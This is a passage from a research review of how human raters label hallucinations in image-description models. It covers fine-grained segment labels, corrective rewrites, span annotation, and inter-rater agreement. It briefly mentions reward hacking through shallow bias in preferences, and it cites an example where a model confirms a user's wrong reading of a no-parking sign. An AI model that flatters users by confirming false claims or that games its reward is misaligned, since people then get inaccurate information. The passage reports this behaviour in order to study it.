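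| Response | Sentences with an error | Average penalty | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 of 2 | 1.20 | 1 of 33 |
| Y | 2 of 5 | 0.98 | 39 of 75 |
| Z | 0 of 2 | 0.11 | 0 of 15 |

Y gets the better score even though more than half of it is false and only one word of X is, because "cushion" makes one of X's two sentences count as false. Gunjal and colleagues found that sentences with only a small wrong part were uncommon in their data, so they lost little by merging segments. The loss would be greater for a model whose remaining errors are mostly single words.

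### Why opinion scored better than description

When using only two classes, Gunjal and colleagues grouped Analysis with Accurate. The resulting reward model penalised hallucinations as intended, but it gave very high scores to subjective analysis. They suspect that harmless commentary is easier to recognise than a correct factual description. For example, a remark that a room feels cosy suits almost any living room, while "a folded blanket rests on a red armchair" could be wrong in several ways. Best-of-n sampling with such a reward would favour responses with more commentary and less description.

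Giving Analysis its own class reduced the problem. The three-class model classified 71% of sentences correctly, but it had more classes to tell apart. When Gunjal and colleagues merged its Accurate and Analysis predictions, it did about as well as the two-class model. They used the three-class version from then on.

Raters then applied the same labels to new descriptions of 50 other images. The truthful share in the table below is the proportion of words not labelled Inaccurate, after excluding all words labelled Analysis.

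| InstructBLIP's descriptions | Truthful share |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.71 |
| Best of 16 | 0.82 |
| Best of 64 | 0.87 |
| Worst of 64 | 0.53 |

InstructBLIP could already produce descriptions much better and much worse than its usual ones, and the reward model could distinguish them. With best-of-16 sampling, the reward model also improved text from models whose outputs were not in its training data, raising the truthful share from 0.48 to 0.71 for mPLUG-OWL and from 0.81 to 0.83 for LLaVA.

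### Training on the marks without pairs

Best-of-64 sampling is too slow for everyday use, so Gunjal and colleagues also trained InstructBLIP directly. DPO needs preference pairs, and M-HalDetect has none. Their variant, fine-grained DPO, compares each segment with the frozen reference model instead of with a rejected response. Let p be the probability of a segment under the policy, given the image and all the text before it, and let p_ref be its probability under the reference model. With r = log(p / p_ref), the loss for one segment is

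−log σ(βr) if the segment is Accurate

−log σ(−βr) if the segment is Inaccurate

At the start of training, r is zero and the loss is 0.69 for both Accurate and Inaccurate segments. With β at 0.5, the value they used, the loss on a segment falls to 0.53 if the probability of an Accurate segment doubles or that of an Inaccurate segment halves.

Ignoring Analysis segments during training raised the truthful share from 0.71 to 0.83, while penalising them along with Inaccurate segments gave 0.70, no better than before training. With more random sampling, the shares were 0.75 and 0.58 respectively.

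Penalising commentary failed to get more facts from InstructBLIP. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that this happened because the model often ends a description with a sentence of analysis and then stops, so training that made the closing sentence less likely also made stopping less likely. The model carried on after it had run out of things it could describe correctly, and started inventing details. This could have happened even if the raters had labelled all those closing sentences correctly.

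These results are weak evidence about helpfulness. Gunjal and colleagues measured the share of words that were truthful so that a model couldn't score well by producing nothing, but a short, vague description can still get a perfect score. They noticed that descriptions had become slightly more generic after training and may have lost precision. Some of the improvement could therefore come from making fewer specific claims, and the truthful share can't distinguish that from better accuracy.

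### Replacing the wrong words

Marking "cushion" as wrong makes a model less likely to use that word, but no more likely to use the correct one, "blanket". Yu and colleagues raised this objection to M-HalDetect when they presented RLHF-V later in 2023. Their raters rewrote only the hallucinated segments of a response. The corrected version became the chosen response in a preference pair and the original became the rejected one.

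Yu and colleagues justify this by splitting the difference between a chosen and a rejected response into three parts:

difference = true preference + shallow bias + noise

True preference is what the rater cares about, such as truthfulness. Shallow bias is any feature, such as a favourite phrase, that appears in chosen responses but isn't why the rater chose them. A model that learns this bias can end up reward hacking. Noise is the variety of ways to say the same thing. More noise means that training needs more data, but it doesn't push training in a wrong direction.

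X and Y differ in all three ways. Y mentions people who aren't in the image, is more than twice as long, and uses "sits" where X uses "is sitting". If a rater instead changes "cushion" to "blanket" in X, the difference between the two versions reflects almost nothing but the true preference. The same is true of the flawed copies that Zhang and colleagues' raters wrote.

The method works less well on Y. No correct word can replace two people who don't exist, so the rater has to delete them, along with the sofa, the remote controls and the bowl. This makes the corrected Y much shorter than the original. If many corrections are deletions, the chosen answers will tend to be shorter, and the shallow bias will return in a weaker form.

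Yu and colleagues also changed the DPO loss. Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the words in a response. Words before the first correction have the same probability in both versions and cancel out. Words after it don't cancel exactly, because different text precedes them, and in a long response they can easily outnumber the corrected words. Yu and colleagues therefore gave corrected words five times the weight:

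score = (sum of log p over unchanged words + 5 × sum of log p over corrected words) / N

where N is the number of unchanged words plus five times the number of corrected words. Dividing by N keeps longer responses from scoring higher just for their length. (The formula really counts tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes.) For X, one corrected word in 33 would have 3% of the total weight without this change. With it, the word has 5/37, or about 14%.

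### What the corrections achieved

Yu and colleagues used a small dataset of 1,400 prompts, with responses from a multimodal model called Muffin. After correction, the responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Training Muffin on them took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

For the evaluation, raters marked hallucinations in each model's responses to 146 prompts, some asking for long descriptions and some for short answers:

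| Model | Responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| LRV | 82.9% |
| LLaVA | 80.8% |
| Muffin (base model for RLHF-V) | 74.7% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 72.6% |
| InstructBLIP | 63.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 61.0% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 61.0% |
| RLHF-V | 55.5% |
| GPT-4V | 45.9% |

RLHF-V gave 81 responses containing hallucinations, compared with 109 from its base model, a relative reduction of 26% across all types of error. The 34.8% reduction reported in the paper's abstract covers only errors about objects.

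The corrections don't deserve credit for all of it, because Yu and colleagues changed two other things. They fine-tuned the model on VQAv2, a dataset of short questions about images with answers from people. They also stopped randomly cropping training images, since a crop can remove an object that the accompanying text mentions. Their tests of separate versions show how much each change mattered, as percentages of responses with each kind of hallucination:

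| Version | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| Fine-tuning on VQAv2 only | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| Full RLHF-V | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |
| RLHF-V with ordinary DPO | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 |
| RLHF-V with image cropping | 18.5 | 13.7 | 14.4 | 59.6 |

Fine-tuning on VQAv2 accounts for half of the overall drop, and it mostly fixed counting errors. Errors about objects and positions fell only when the corrections were added, which is good evidence that the corrections taught the model something the short answers had not. The evidence for the fivefold weight is much weaker. The difference between 57.5% and 55.5% is three responses out of 146, though Yu and colleagues present the weight as an advantage.

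They also compared corrections with whole-response labels. When they replaced their data with 2,200 of the hallucination preferences from LLaVA-RLHF, the model improved more slowly. Training on about 200 corrections gave a similar hallucination rate to training on roughly ten times as many preferences. However, the preferences concerned responses from a different model, which may have made them less useful for training Muffin. Rewriting a response probably also takes longer than choosing between two, so using corrections would reduce raters' time by less than it reduces the number of labels.

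### Did helpfulness suffer?

Yu and colleagues conclude that RLHF-V became more trustworthy without becoming less helpful. Their own scores are more mixed. GPT-4 graded responses against reference answers, with 30 questions in each of the first three categories:

| Measure | Muffin | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 89.3 | 93.1 |
| Detailed description | 79.7 | 75.3 |
| Complex reasoning | 97.7 | 91.6 |
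| Informativeness on MMHal-Bench | 33.4 | 40.0 |

With so few questions, a drop of four to six points could be chance. Still, a decline in detailed description is to be expected when raters remove false details and never add missing ones.

Models often invent objects that are typical of a scene, such as people, couches and remote controls in a living room. For typical living-room objects, GPT-4V's hallucination rate was 8.2% across all images and 19.4% in living rooms, while RLHF-V's rose only from 5.5% to 8.0%. Yu and colleagues credit the corrections with teaching RLHF-V where reasonable guesses end. That may be right, but GPT-4V also mentioned 2.1 times as many objects per response, which gave it more chances to name a wrong one.

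They tried to restore the missing detail by fine-tuning their model on 1,200 long descriptions from GPT-4V. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, but the share of responses with a hallucination rose back from 55.5% to 75.3%. They attribute this to GPT-4V's descriptions containing details the smaller model couldn't detect, which trained it to produce details whether or not it could detect them. Raters' corrections to the model's own responses stay much closer to what the model can detect.

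### Recording omissions as well as errors

That result suggests a risk in asking raters to add what a model left out. For *ImageInWords* (2024), raters corrected model-written captions of individual objects and added missing detail. This made the captions more complete but required much more writing, and a small model trained on them might have the same problem that RLHF-V had with GPT-4V's descriptions.

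Raters can also note what is missing without writing it into the response, which takes less work. In *ViGoR*, Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) had 15 professional raters assess 15,440 descriptions over about three weeks. For each sentence with an error, the rater marked it as an invented object, a wrong attribute, relationship or location, or an unreasonable guess. The rater also judged whether the sentence offered a thoughtful interpretation of the image, labeled on the form as creativity. Raters then rated the description's overall level of detail and listed the elements it had missed. With this form, a rater could record that X leaves out the slipper and that Z leaves out nearly everything.

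Yan and colleagues then sampled five descriptions per image from LLaVA, kept the best and fine-tuned LLaVA on it. They chose the best description based on errors and used positive scores only to break ties. They also deleted any sentence that mentioned a nonexistent object. When GPT-4V ranked four models' descriptions on how completely they covered the image, the version trained with human feedback alone had an average rank of 2.96, where 1 is best. A version that used an automatic object detector instead of raters averaged 2.06. The raters had recorded omissions, but under this selection rule those records had little chance of affecting which description was kept.

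Yan and colleagues also tested whether judging sentences separately works better than judging whole descriptions. On MME, a benchmark of short factual questions about images, LLaVA scored 960 before training, 1,027 with a whole-description reward and 1,309 with a sentence-level one. The comparison is less decisive than it looks, partly because the whole-description reward was negative whenever a single sentence had an error. It treated a description with one error like one that was wrong throughout, whereas a rater's overall preference would contain more information. The paper also reports the same score, 1,309.3, for its complete system, which includes the object detector, so the sentence-level labels may not explain the whole gain.

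### The fewest characters that make an answer correct

More recent projects have moved to smaller spans. In *HalLoc*, Park, Kim and Kim (2025) criticised M-HalDetect's segments for mixing correct and hallucinated words, although a machine labelled their own dataset. The most detailed guidelines for human raters are in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026), which introduces SHEEP, a dataset of 20,000 answers in English, French, Italian and Chinese to questions about images. Five models wrote 18,400 of the answers, and people wrote the rest with deliberate mistakes. Three raters marked nearly every answer.

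The main instruction is to mark only the fewest characters that someone would have to edit or delete to make the answer correct. Raters should prefer content words, avoid marking full sentences and mark separate errors separately. They also label each span as invention, mischaracterisation, misread text, miscounting or other. In an example from *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), an image shows three apples and the answer is "There are five apples and a banana". The rater marks "five" as miscounting and "a banana" as invention.

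The guidelines also settle some cases that older protocols left vague. A rater should mark "Thailand" if a response places a generic tropical beach there, but should accept "Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in view. Raters never mark words like "it seems" as errors, and instead judge the claim that follows. Outside facts generally count as hallucinations if the image can't confirm them. This rule applies to Y's false claim about dogs' eyesight, but it would also apply to a true one, such as that dogs see fewer colours than people. A user might well want to know that, so here the definition of faithfulness conflicts with helpfulness.

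### How well raters agreed on the spans

Mickus and colleagues measured how often raters agreed that an answer contained any hallucination at all, on a scale where 0 is what random choices would give and 1 is perfect agreement:

| Answers | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Random selection from the models | 0.41 |
| Models' answers preselected by another model | 0.46 |
| Written by people | 0.57 |

On this scale, 0.41 means that two raters gave the same verdict about 70% of the time. Agreement was highest on the answers written by people, but those people were told to include one kind of mistake and to make sure that a rater could find it from the image. Models' errors don't necessarily meet these conditions.

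Raters found it harder to agree on the exact words. The usual measure is intersection over union, which divides the number of characters that both raters marked by the number that at least one of them marked. Suppose one rater marks "cushion" and another marks "a cushion on it". They have found the same error, but the overlap is 7 characters out of 15, or 0.47. On the preselected answers, the average overlap was 0.42. It fell to 0.31 when the raters also had to choose the same type.

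Raters most often confused invention with mischaracterisation, and X shows why. There is no cushion in the room, so the word "cushion" could be an invention. But there is a blanket where the answer places the cushion, so the word could also be a wrong description of the blanket. A rater can defend either label, and the correction is the same for both.

Mickus and colleagues print one case in full. A model answers in French that a black sheep is grazing and adds details about its lowered head and the green lawn. All three raters marked invented content. One marked about 90 characters in four pieces, another marked about 110 in two, and the third marked the entire answer, despite the instruction to mark as little as possible. If the sheep isn't there, no small edit can repair an answer that is entirely about it, so it isn't obvious how to apply that instruction.

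SHEEP keeps these disagreements in the data. Each character gets a value of 0.33, 0.67 or 1.00, depending on whether one, two or three raters marked it (*SKstars at SHROOM*, 2026). A reward could then penalise text more heavily when all three raters marked it than when only one did. So far, researchers have mainly used the labels to test hallucination detectors. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 600 submissions from 27 teams to a competition based on the labels.

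### What a mark on the text can't record

SHEEP's definition explicitly concerns whether an answer is correct and leaves out how much of the image it covers. Under its rules, a rater marks nothing in Z and only "cushion" in X, with no mark for the missing slipper. Corrections also ignore coverage. A rater following RLHF-V's protocol would leave Z unchanged, which produces no preference pair, so Z gives training no signal that an empty answer is bad.

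Raters who look only for false claims about the image also have no reason to mark weak or irrelevant arguments. Yu and colleagues show a kitchen photograph with a question about the time of day. LLaVA-RLHF correctly answers that it is daytime, then adds a long argument that the bottles, cups and bowls support this because people are more active during the day. The objects may all be in the picture, but the argument is weak and nobody asked for it.

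The size of a span also doesn't show how much an error matters. If a response misreads one digit of the dose on a medicine label, the smallest correction is a single character, while removing a mention of an invented vase of flowers in the background might take thirty. A reward that only counts marked characters would penalize the vase far more than the wrong dose.

Marked words can cover more than truth if raters can mark them for other reasons. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had raters highlight passages they liked or disliked in text-only answers to questions about documents. Raters ticked reasons for each highlight, including false statements, irrelevance, wordiness and a lack of useful detail. To flag an omission, a rater still has to highlight existing words, but can choose a thin passage and tick the box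 for missing depth. After highlighting, the rater chose the better of two responses overall.

Choosing a response and marking spans took raters 455 seconds per pair on average, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for choosing alone. Most of the time evidently went into reading. Agreement was moderate on the overall choice, at 0.47 on a chance-corrected scale, and negligible on exact spans. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the low agreement on spans matters less than it seems, because raters weren't asked to mark everything and might well endorse a colleague's mark if they saw it. That argument is reasonable for likes and dislikes but less reassuring for hallucinations, since an unmarked error may count as a correct claim, as it did in M-HalDetect.

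They then had a language model revise each response, fixing one disliked passage at a time, and trained on every before-and-after pair. Human judges preferred the resulting model to one trained on the overall choices by 169 Elo points, or roughly 73 wins in 100, though the 95% interval runs from 4 to 247 points. Ordinary DPO sometimes failed catastrophically on these pairs, which differed by only one edit. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two versions, so it can fall while both become less likely. Ordinary DPO worked almost as well as the weighted version on Yu and colleagues' pairs, which were also nearly identical, so small edits don't always cause the problem.

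## Do separate questions give better labels?

Forms that ask about hallucination and helpfulness separately rely on raters being able to judge the two separately. The resulting labels could be better in several senses. Raters might agree with each other more, their labels might match experts' judgements more closely, or the two answers might carry different information that a single answer would hide from a developer.

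A question can pass one of these tests and fail another. Raters would agree almost perfectly on which of two responses is longer, but their answers wouldn't help reduce hallucination. They would also agree perfectly about Y, the living-room description with two invented people on an invented sofa, if they all overlooked the invented details. Most of the evidence comes from text-only models, where raters have no image to check.

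### Agreement between raters

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) made the most direct comparison. Raters checked chatbot responses against 14 categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violation, and then ranked the responses to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers also collected single overall preference labels for responses from the first round of training.

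The paper gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other answers the question. Raters can easily say that the answer is more helpful and the refusal is safer. But to make one overall choice, they have to decide how much each quality counts, and they may decide differently. Raters agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% on the overall choice.

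These are raw percentages, and raters who flip coins also agree some of the time. The usual correction is

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

which gives 0 for random answers and 1 for perfect agreement. With two equally popular options, chance agreement is 50%, and the figures become:

| Question | Raw agreement | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 69.00% | 0.38 |
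| Safety | 66.53% | 0.33 |
| Single overall choice | 61.65% | 0.23 |

The separate questions still have higher agreement after correcting for chance if chance agreement is the same for all three. It might differ, because it rises when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose raters could call two responses equally safe and did so for 73% of pairs. Two raters answering at random in those proportions would agree 57% of the time, and corrected agreement on safety would be 0.22, no better than for the overall choice. Ties that frequent are unlikely here, because the starting model gave harmful responses to about half of the evaluation prompts and many pairs therefore probably differed in safety.

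Correcting for chance agreement can matter much more for hallucination. Suppose raters say that 10% of responses contain a hallucination. Two raters answering at random at that rate would agree 82% of the time, so a raw agreement of 85% would be only 0.17 after correction. If raters saw hallucinations in half of the responses, the same 85% would be 0.70 after correction.

Even if separate questions improve safety labels, the gain may not carry over to hallucination. On a dangerous prompt, helpfulness and safety conflict because more complete instructions do more harm. An overall question forces raters to make a hard trade-off, so splitting it should help a good deal. Faithfulness and helpfulness conflict less often, since most people who ask for a description want a true one. The two do conflict in X and Y, but a response that called the dog a cat would lose on both. Raters can also usually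 recognise a harmful response by reading it, but to find a hallucination they have to compare the description with the image.

Other text datasets suggest that a narrower question doesn't always produce much more agreement. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 raters scored responses from 0 to 4 on five qualities, with at least three raters for each response. Chance-corrected agreement in the final dataset was almost the same for correctness (0.793) as for helpfulness (0.791), even though correctness sounds more objective.

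In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) analysed MultiPref, another text dataset, in which several raters compared the same two responses. Raters took opposite sides on 45.64% of pairs when choosing the better response overall, and still did so on 42.77% when judging only helpfulness. But their harmlessness judgements were fully consistent on 87.11% of examples, perhaps because many contained nothing harmful to disagree about. Whatever the reason, harmlessness again looks like a poor guide to how raters handle other qualities.

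Better instructions can matter as much as separate questions. In pilot rounds for Multimodal RewardBench, which does use images, some raters flagged details that couldn't be determined from the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Yasunaga and colleagues then told raters to focus on major errors and omissions. After that, all three raters agreed about correctness on 75% of responses, up from 61%. For a yes-or-no question, this means two raters picked at random agreed 83% of the time, up from 74%. That nine-point gain is larger than the five to seven points Dai and colleagues gained with separate questions.

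The clearer instructions also raised the researchers' measure of agreement on the overall comparison from 0.63 to 0.75. Some of the apparent benefit of splitting a question may therefore come from defining it more carefully, which a developer could also do without splitting it.

### Agreement with experts

Dai and colleagues had researchers inspect 10% of the labels. The researchers agreed with at least 90% of the labels from the separate questions, but with fewer than 80% of those from the overall question. However, 90% was also the minimum for accepting a batch, so that figure partly reflects which batches the researchers accepted.

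The researcher may reject an overall label because they care more about safety than the rater does, not because the rater made a mistake. Separate questions are still useful in that case, because they let the developer choose the weights instead of leaving that choice to each rater.

Early consultations in this study showed that raters could find the artificial split between the two qualities hard to understand, so the researchers wrote two guides with explanations and examples. They also kept only 70 of about 200 candidates after a test that required 90% accuracy. The results might be worse with less selective recruitment, such as the five-question test that Sun and colleagues used for LLaVA-RLHF.

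*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used two groups of raters from Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. One group looked for ten kinds of error in text responses, answering yes or no for each. A different group gave the same responses an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The 900 responses were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, taken from four models and from human-written references.

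In a second experiment with 1,500 new responses, the researchers used hidden instructions to change how confident the models sounded. They also carefully checked a sample of 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. In the table, a factual error is a false statement about the world. An inconsistency misstates something in the prompt, such as when a summary changes what the article said.

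| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, raters | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, raters | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Raters reported the fewest errors in the confident responses, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' sample works out to about 60 responses per instruction, so the rise in their count from 20.3% to 24.6% amounts to about two responses and could be chance. The gap between the raters' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% is far too large to be chance. The researchers acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased, but bias alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

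The inconsistency figures are the closest parallel to hallucination about an image, because a rater can check a summary against the article, or a description against the photograph, without outside knowledge. Yet raters reported only a third as many inconsistencies as the researchers did, and about a seventh as many when the response sounded confident.

Time pressure probably played a part. Raters earned 60 pence for checking a pair of responses, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time they had to read the prompt and both responses, answer a list of questions about each response, and look up any doubtful facts.

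These results don't favour the overall question either. Overall scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive a response seemed, so confident wording may well raise them too. Y would benefit under either form of question, because it describes its invented people, sofa, remote controls and bowl without hesitation.

### Training models on both kinds of label

Another way to compare labels is to train models on them. For Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, 28 raters compared text responses on helpfulness, on harmlessness and in a single overall choice. The researchers then trained three small chat models on the separate labels and on the overall ones. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won against its own starting version:

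| Starting model | Helpfulness, overall labels | Helpfulness, separate labels | Harmlessness, overall labels | Harmlessness, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 86.5 |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3 | 87.4 | 88.6 | 94.0 |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 86.8 | 92.5 |

The separate labels did better in all six comparisons, but the researchers changed the training method along with the labels. They used ordinary reinforcement learning for the overall labels and Safe RLHF, which rewards helpfulness while limiting harm, for the separate labels. The change in method could account for some or all of the difference.

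The overall labels may also have been better than a typical single-question form would produce. The same raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, which could have made their overall choices more careful, and they saw labels and explanations suggested by GPT-4. Raters agreed with the researchers 83.8% of the time, compared with 86.2% for GPT-4. Because the raters had seen GPT-4's suggestions, their agreement rate doesn't reliably show how well people judge unaided.

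A larger problem with applying the result to hallucination is that the "helpfulness" label already combines truth with usefulness, the two qualities that a developer of image models wants to separate. The guidelines for judging helpfulness make accuracy the highest priority, ahead of informativeness. A response that gets the main point right but makes a mistake in supplementary content counts as incorrect.

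### Two scores, or the same score twice?

A separate question about truth is most useful if raters give truth little weight in their overall judgements. Hosking and colleagues tested this in their first experiment by estimating how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. They used a lasso regression, which gives each kind of error a weight and sets the weight to zero if the error adds little to the prediction. Six of the ten kinds had some effect. Refusing to answer lowered scores the most, while factual errors and inconsistencies had much smaller weights.

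That supports asking about truth separately, because a response could easily get a good overall score despite a false claim. But the regression relied on raters to find the errors, and the second experiment suggests that such raters miss most of them. The regression treats a response with an unnoticed error as correct, so it underestimates how much errors lower the overall score. People might penalise false claims quite heavily once they notice them.

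The HelpSteer2 scores suggest that raters can give nearly the same answer to two separate questions. Correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.943, up from 0.853 in the original HelpSteer dataset. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that newer models write so coherently that factual accuracy now matters more in deciding how helpful a response is. Averaging may also have raised the correlation by reducing noise, since HelpSteer2 averages several raters' scores for each response and HelpSteer had only one rater.

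The rating guidelines make some overlap between helpfulness and correctness inevitable. They describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating", and their correctness scale also covers completeness. Z, which says only that the photo appears to show an animal indoors, would score poorly on correctness because it leaves out so much, even though nothing in it is false. Raters also had separate checkboxes for incorrect information and missing key information, which would distinguish Y's inventions from Z's omissions more clearly than the correctness score does.

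Raters' mistakes on the two questions also seem to be related. Individual raters' agreement of about 0.79 implies that an average of three scores has a reliability of about 0.92, meaning that 92% of its variation isn't noise. If raters' mistakes on correctness and helpfulness were unrelated, the two averages could not correlate much above 0.92, even if the two qualities were identical. The reported correlation is slightly higher. This rough calculation suggests that raters who are too generous on one question tend to be too generous on the other.

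Even with a correlation of 0.943, the second question can still add information. If the scores followed a bell curve, the response rated more correct would be rated less helpful in about 11% of randomly chosen pairs, or roughly 1,100 pairs in a dataset of 10,000. Some of those reversals would be noise, but the rest would be the cases where a developer most needs to know why a rater preferred one response.

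Hosking and colleagues tested more directly whether one judgement affects another. They showed raters some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these responses down for relevance, and they did not report more repetition or refusals. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, even though neither depends on the prompt.

This is a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a response affects the score for a specific quality. It happened even though raters were instructed to judge each kind of error separately where possible and, for example, to mark the facts in a correct but irrelevant response as fine.

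The same could happen with images. Suppose a user asks what breed the dog is and the response accurately describes the armchair. The response is unhelpful but faithful to the image. An annoyed rater might record a hallucination that isn't there, and a reward model trained on that label would learn to penalise a true description. Assigning the hallucination and helpfulness questions to different raters might not solve this, because the raters in Hosking and colleagues' experiment formed a poor impression of the mismatched responses while checking for errors, before they reached the question about overall quality.

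Raters who checked for errors before giving an overall score gave scores that were more closely related to the errors than those from the group who gave only overall scores. Checking for errors first had changed what they considered a good response. A developer might want this, because it makes the overall label more sensitive to false claims, but it also makes the label a worse record of what users would prefer if nobody had told them to look for errors.

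Multimodal RewardBench provides some evidence that preference and correctness differ for image-based answers. In about half of its pairs for general image tasks, raters preferred one response although both had the same verdict on correctness. Preference clearly adds something to a yes-or-no verdict, but it may add only finer judgements of accuracy, such as which response had fewer minor errors.

The opposite case, where raters call one response incorrect but prefer it anyway, would be more revealing. The published pairs can't show how often this happened, because a correct response always counts as the winner over an incorrect one.

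### What is missing for images

None of the image projects described so far gave some raters a single overall question and others separate questions about the same responses. The case for separate questions about images therefore rests on text studies and general arguments.

The available agreement figures for images are not especially encouraging. SHEEP's raters agreed only moderately on whether a model's answer contained any hallucination. Their agreement was no higher than that of CH-Wang and colleagues' raters, who made an overall choice between two text responses. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but asking only about hallucination evidently doesn't guarantee high agreement.

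Separate questions may also help more with hallucination than with helpfulness. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters asked for a preference often have no settled one and make up an answer on the spot. In their analysis of text datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The shift in the average suggests that these raters leaned in one direction instead of just adding noise.

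Most of those ratings concerned values. Whether there is a sofa behind the dog is a matter of fact that careful raters should be able to settle. Helpfulness is more open to interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another practical enough to act on. Each could rate consistently and still be judging a different quality from the others. Repeating a question would expose raters who answer at random, but not this kind of misunderstanding, so the form also needs a definition of helpfulness for the task.

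A direct test on images would not be hard to design. Researchers could show all raters the same responses and randomly assign each rater to make an overall choice, answer separate questions about faithfulness and helpfulness, or judge faithfulness alone. Experts with plenty of time could check every claim against the image. Researchers could also measure the halo effect by including a few accurate descriptions that don't answer the user's question, and measure how often raters contradict themselves by repeating some pairs a few weeks later. The most useful results would be how often raters choose the less faithful response overall, and in how many of those cases they identify it as less faithful when asked separately.

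## Why is it hard to check a response against an image?

Checking a description against a photograph can be hard even though the evidence is right there, because a description makes many claims of different kinds. Looking at the picture settles some of them immediately but can't settle others. Y, the living-room description with two invented people, has 75 words and about 30 separate claims, depending on how finely one divides them. These include that there is a dog, that it is small, that it is black, that it is sitting, and that the floor is wooden.

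### What each kind of claim takes to check

Suppose response Y correctly mentions a slipper on the floor but also mentions a bowl of water that isn't there. A rater can confirm the slipper by finding it, but to reject the bowl, they have to search the whole floor, including the shadow under the armchair, and trust that they missed nothing. False claims about small objects therefore take longer to check than true ones, and a rater in a hurry may well accept them.

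Some responses invent an object and then a story around it. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Hal-Eval*, call this event hallucination and found that it made up a larger share of hallucinations in longer descriptions. Y's two people, who are watching from a sofa behind the dog, are an example. A rater who sees that nobody is there can reject the whole story. But if the form asks which response has fewer hallucinations, the rater has to count the errors, which is harder because the people, the sofa and the watching could be one error or three.

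Attributes are often a matter of degree. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Zekas and colleagues, 2026), a model labelled the attributes of objects in photographs. It called the same bed "rough" in one run and "smooth fabric" in another, and it sometimes labelled metal objects as wooden. People also have to guess how a surface feels from a photograph. For other attributes, raters need to know how much error to allow. *DreamRealm* (Cui, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives "approximately 12:20" as the correct reading of one clock and lists 12:15 and 12:25 among the wrong ones. A rater without that list might reasonably accept either.

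A rater checking a count first has to decide what to include. If a living room has one dog in it and another on the television screen, "two dogs" is right only if the one on the screen counts. Positions depend on viewpoint, since "left" can mean the viewer's left or that of a person in the picture. A flat image also makes it hard to tell "beside" from "behind". Some position errors are slight. In *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, a model's response places a telephone on a stack of papers, but the telephone is directly on the desk.

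Claims about text in an image are the easiest to check, provided the text is legible and the rater reads it. In another example from the same paper, a no-parking sign gives the hours as 8 am to 2 pm. The user suggests 7 am to 7 pm and asks the model to double-check, and the model confirms the wrong hours. A rater who reads only the conversation sees the user and the model agree.

Charts combine several of these steps. For the poverty map in Zhang and colleagues' example, a rater has to find California, judge its shade of purple and match that shade to the legend. A rater who checked only the conclusion would miss the misread range in the weaker response. With videos, which account for about one in seven of their prompts, the rater also has to find the right moment, and can reject the claim that a dog barks at some point only by watching to the end. A medical scan may contain all the evidence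 that a patient has a tumour, but an ordinary rater can confirm only that there is a pale patch.

Raters for *Contextualized Evaluation* checked objects and their number, attributes, relations and visible text. Of the errors they marked, 62% were invented objects, 20% wrong attributes and 15% wrong relations. These figures cover only the errors that raters noticed. If raters overlook a telephone described in the wrong place more often than an invented cat, the 15% figure for wrong relations is too low.

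Wang, Zekas and colleagues compared people's scores with a language model's for different kinds of claim. Five master's students scored answers from 0 to 5, and the model scored the same answers by comparing them with reference facts. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.93 for objects, 0.85 for relationships and 0.80 for attributes. This doesn't show how often two people would agree with each other, but the lowest figure being for attributes fits the idea that they are a matter of degree. Someone has to decide how much credit "dark red" deserves when the reference is "red".

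A rater may also see more detail than the model did. Sun and colleagues' larger model received images at only 336 by 336 pixels. A rater who views the original photograph can confirm a detail that was too blurry for the model to make out, so a lucky guess gets the same label as a correct observation. Sun and colleagues describe a similar problem with the example answers used in earlier training. The writers don't know what the model can see, so their examples teach it to speculate.

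### Claims that go beyond the picture

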